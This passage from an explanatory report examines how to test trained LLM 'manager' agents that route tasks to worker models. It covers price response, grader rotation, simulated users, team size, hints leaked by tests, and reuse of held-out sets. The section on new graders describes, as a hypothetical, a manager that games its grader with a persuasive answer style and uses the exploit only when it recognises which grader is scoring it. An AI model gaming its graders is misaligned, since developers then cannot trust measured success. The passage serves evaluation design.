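| Normal | 23.2% | 68.2% | \$0.00021 |
| Ten times normal | 0.0% | 67.1% | \$0.00015 |

The manager clearly responds to the price, but the researchers tested it only at the three prices used in training, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do at a new one. They could test this by training at the lowest and highest prices and holding out the normal one.

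The response also seems too strong. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 times the fraction of the budget that the manager spends. The budget in this test was \$0.05. An answer from gpt-oss-120b alone costs about \$0.0019 at the normal price, averaged over the paper's five benchmarks, so the penalty is about 0.002, or 0.02 at ten times the price. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b alone answers 79.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the cheapest model alone, a difference of 0.147. Calling gpt-oss-120b should therefore be worthwhile even at ten times the price.

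The main version of MeterRouter scored 83.6% on the same benchmark at normal prices, 15 points more than the version trained at three prices. Training included budgets as low as \$0.001, which may explain the gap by teaching the manager to avoid expensive models even when it could afford them. A manager trained under varying conditions can therefore learn to respond to them and still make poor choices.

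### New graders and simulated users

If every round uses the same grader, a manager can exploit it in all of them. Suppose the manager solves 60% of the tasks in every family and has learned a style of answer that makes the grader accept half of the wrong ones. Its measured success is then 80% on both training and held-out families, so rotating the tasks does not reveal the exploit. A second grader that was not used in training could reveal the gap between measured and actual success, unless it makes the same mistakes.

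Results from Garg and Sagtani show why developers should compare graders on each family separately. They used both a judge model and a check of the chosen option to estimate how much the largest model improves on the smallest. The judge's estimate was too low on MMLU (15.9 points, compared with 28.9 from the check) and too high on MedQA (50.7 points, compared with 40.4), so a single correction for its bias would make one of the two estimates worse. Garg and Sagtani suggest that the judge gave high scores to confident, well-structured medical answers even when they chose the wrong option.

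Developers could also rotate graders during training, so that an exploit works only part of the time. This weakens the incentive but may not remove it. If an exploit gains 0.20 under one of three graders and loses 0.05 under each of the others, it still gains about 0.03 on average. A manager that can tell which grader is in use could also use the exploit only with the grader that rewards it.

A system that talks to people can overfit to a simulated user, a model that plays a person during training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents overfitted to one simulated environment and failed when conditions changed. It adds that training with a varied population of partners can also fail, because the agents may develop shared habits that don't work with humans. Both are general warnings from reinforcement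 learning and are not based on measurements of managers.

When developers test a manager with a new simulated user, the simulator itself may fail. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) trained simulated shoppers on conversations with nine shopping agents and tested them with four others. It describes a simulator whose errors vary by agent and compound as the conversation gets longer. If a manager's score drops with a new simulated user, developers therefore need some conversations with real people to tell whether the manager or the simulator caused the drop.

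### Larger teams

Rotation could also cover team size, which Zhang lists as an open problem. The public figures for Kimi's increase from 100 to 300 workers do not show whether the manager was trained with the larger team, or how well it would handle that team without such training.

Adding workers could overload the manager even if each worker performs as before. If each worker returns a 500-token summary, the manager has to read 50,000 tokens from 100 workers and 150,000 from 300. Developers could test the effect by running one manager on the same tasks with limits of 100 and 300 workers, then comparing success, cost and time. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy varied by less than one point across limits of four, five and six workers. But they appear to have trained a separate manager for each limit, and most of the agent teams stopped before reaching the limit.

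### Hints in the test itself

A held-out test can still mislead if it gives the manager information it would not have in real use. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put faults into a chain of arithmetic steps and measured how often the final answer was still correct. In one condition, the model received the correct result of the previous step and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from hidden faults in 16 of 24 cases.

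When the researchers removed the correct result but left the permission in place, recovery fell to two of the 24 cases (0.08), no better than for policies that did not try to correct faults. The hint had therefore produced most of the apparent skill, as Chen and colleagues conclude. A single Claude model carried out every step of the chain, so the result shows a risk in test design but does not measure how real multi-agent systems perform.

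A rotation test could easily contain a similar hint. If every prompt begins with "Programming problem" or "Legal question", a manager can pick a worker from the label without understanding the request. In another *OrchestraBench* experiment, a rule-based router that relied on labels and keywords chose correctly in all 16 cases where these matched the request, but in none of the ten where they were missing or misleading. A simple program that compared the text of the request with examples got all ten right. The researchers designed those ten cases to defeat the rule, so they do not show how often it would fail in practice.

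### Repeated use of the held-out families

Held-out families stop being independent of the design once developers use the results to make decisions. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a manager, each with a true success rate of 50%, on 400 held-out tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If these errors are independent, the best version will score about 54.7% on average, which looks like an improvement of nearly five points. Testing all versions on the same tasks usually makes their errors more similar, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

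Rotation does not prevent this, because every family influences the design by the end of the third round. The final set gives an unbiased estimate only if the developers choose the reward, prompts, workers and stopping point before they look at it. If they change the manager after a disappointing result, they need a new final set.
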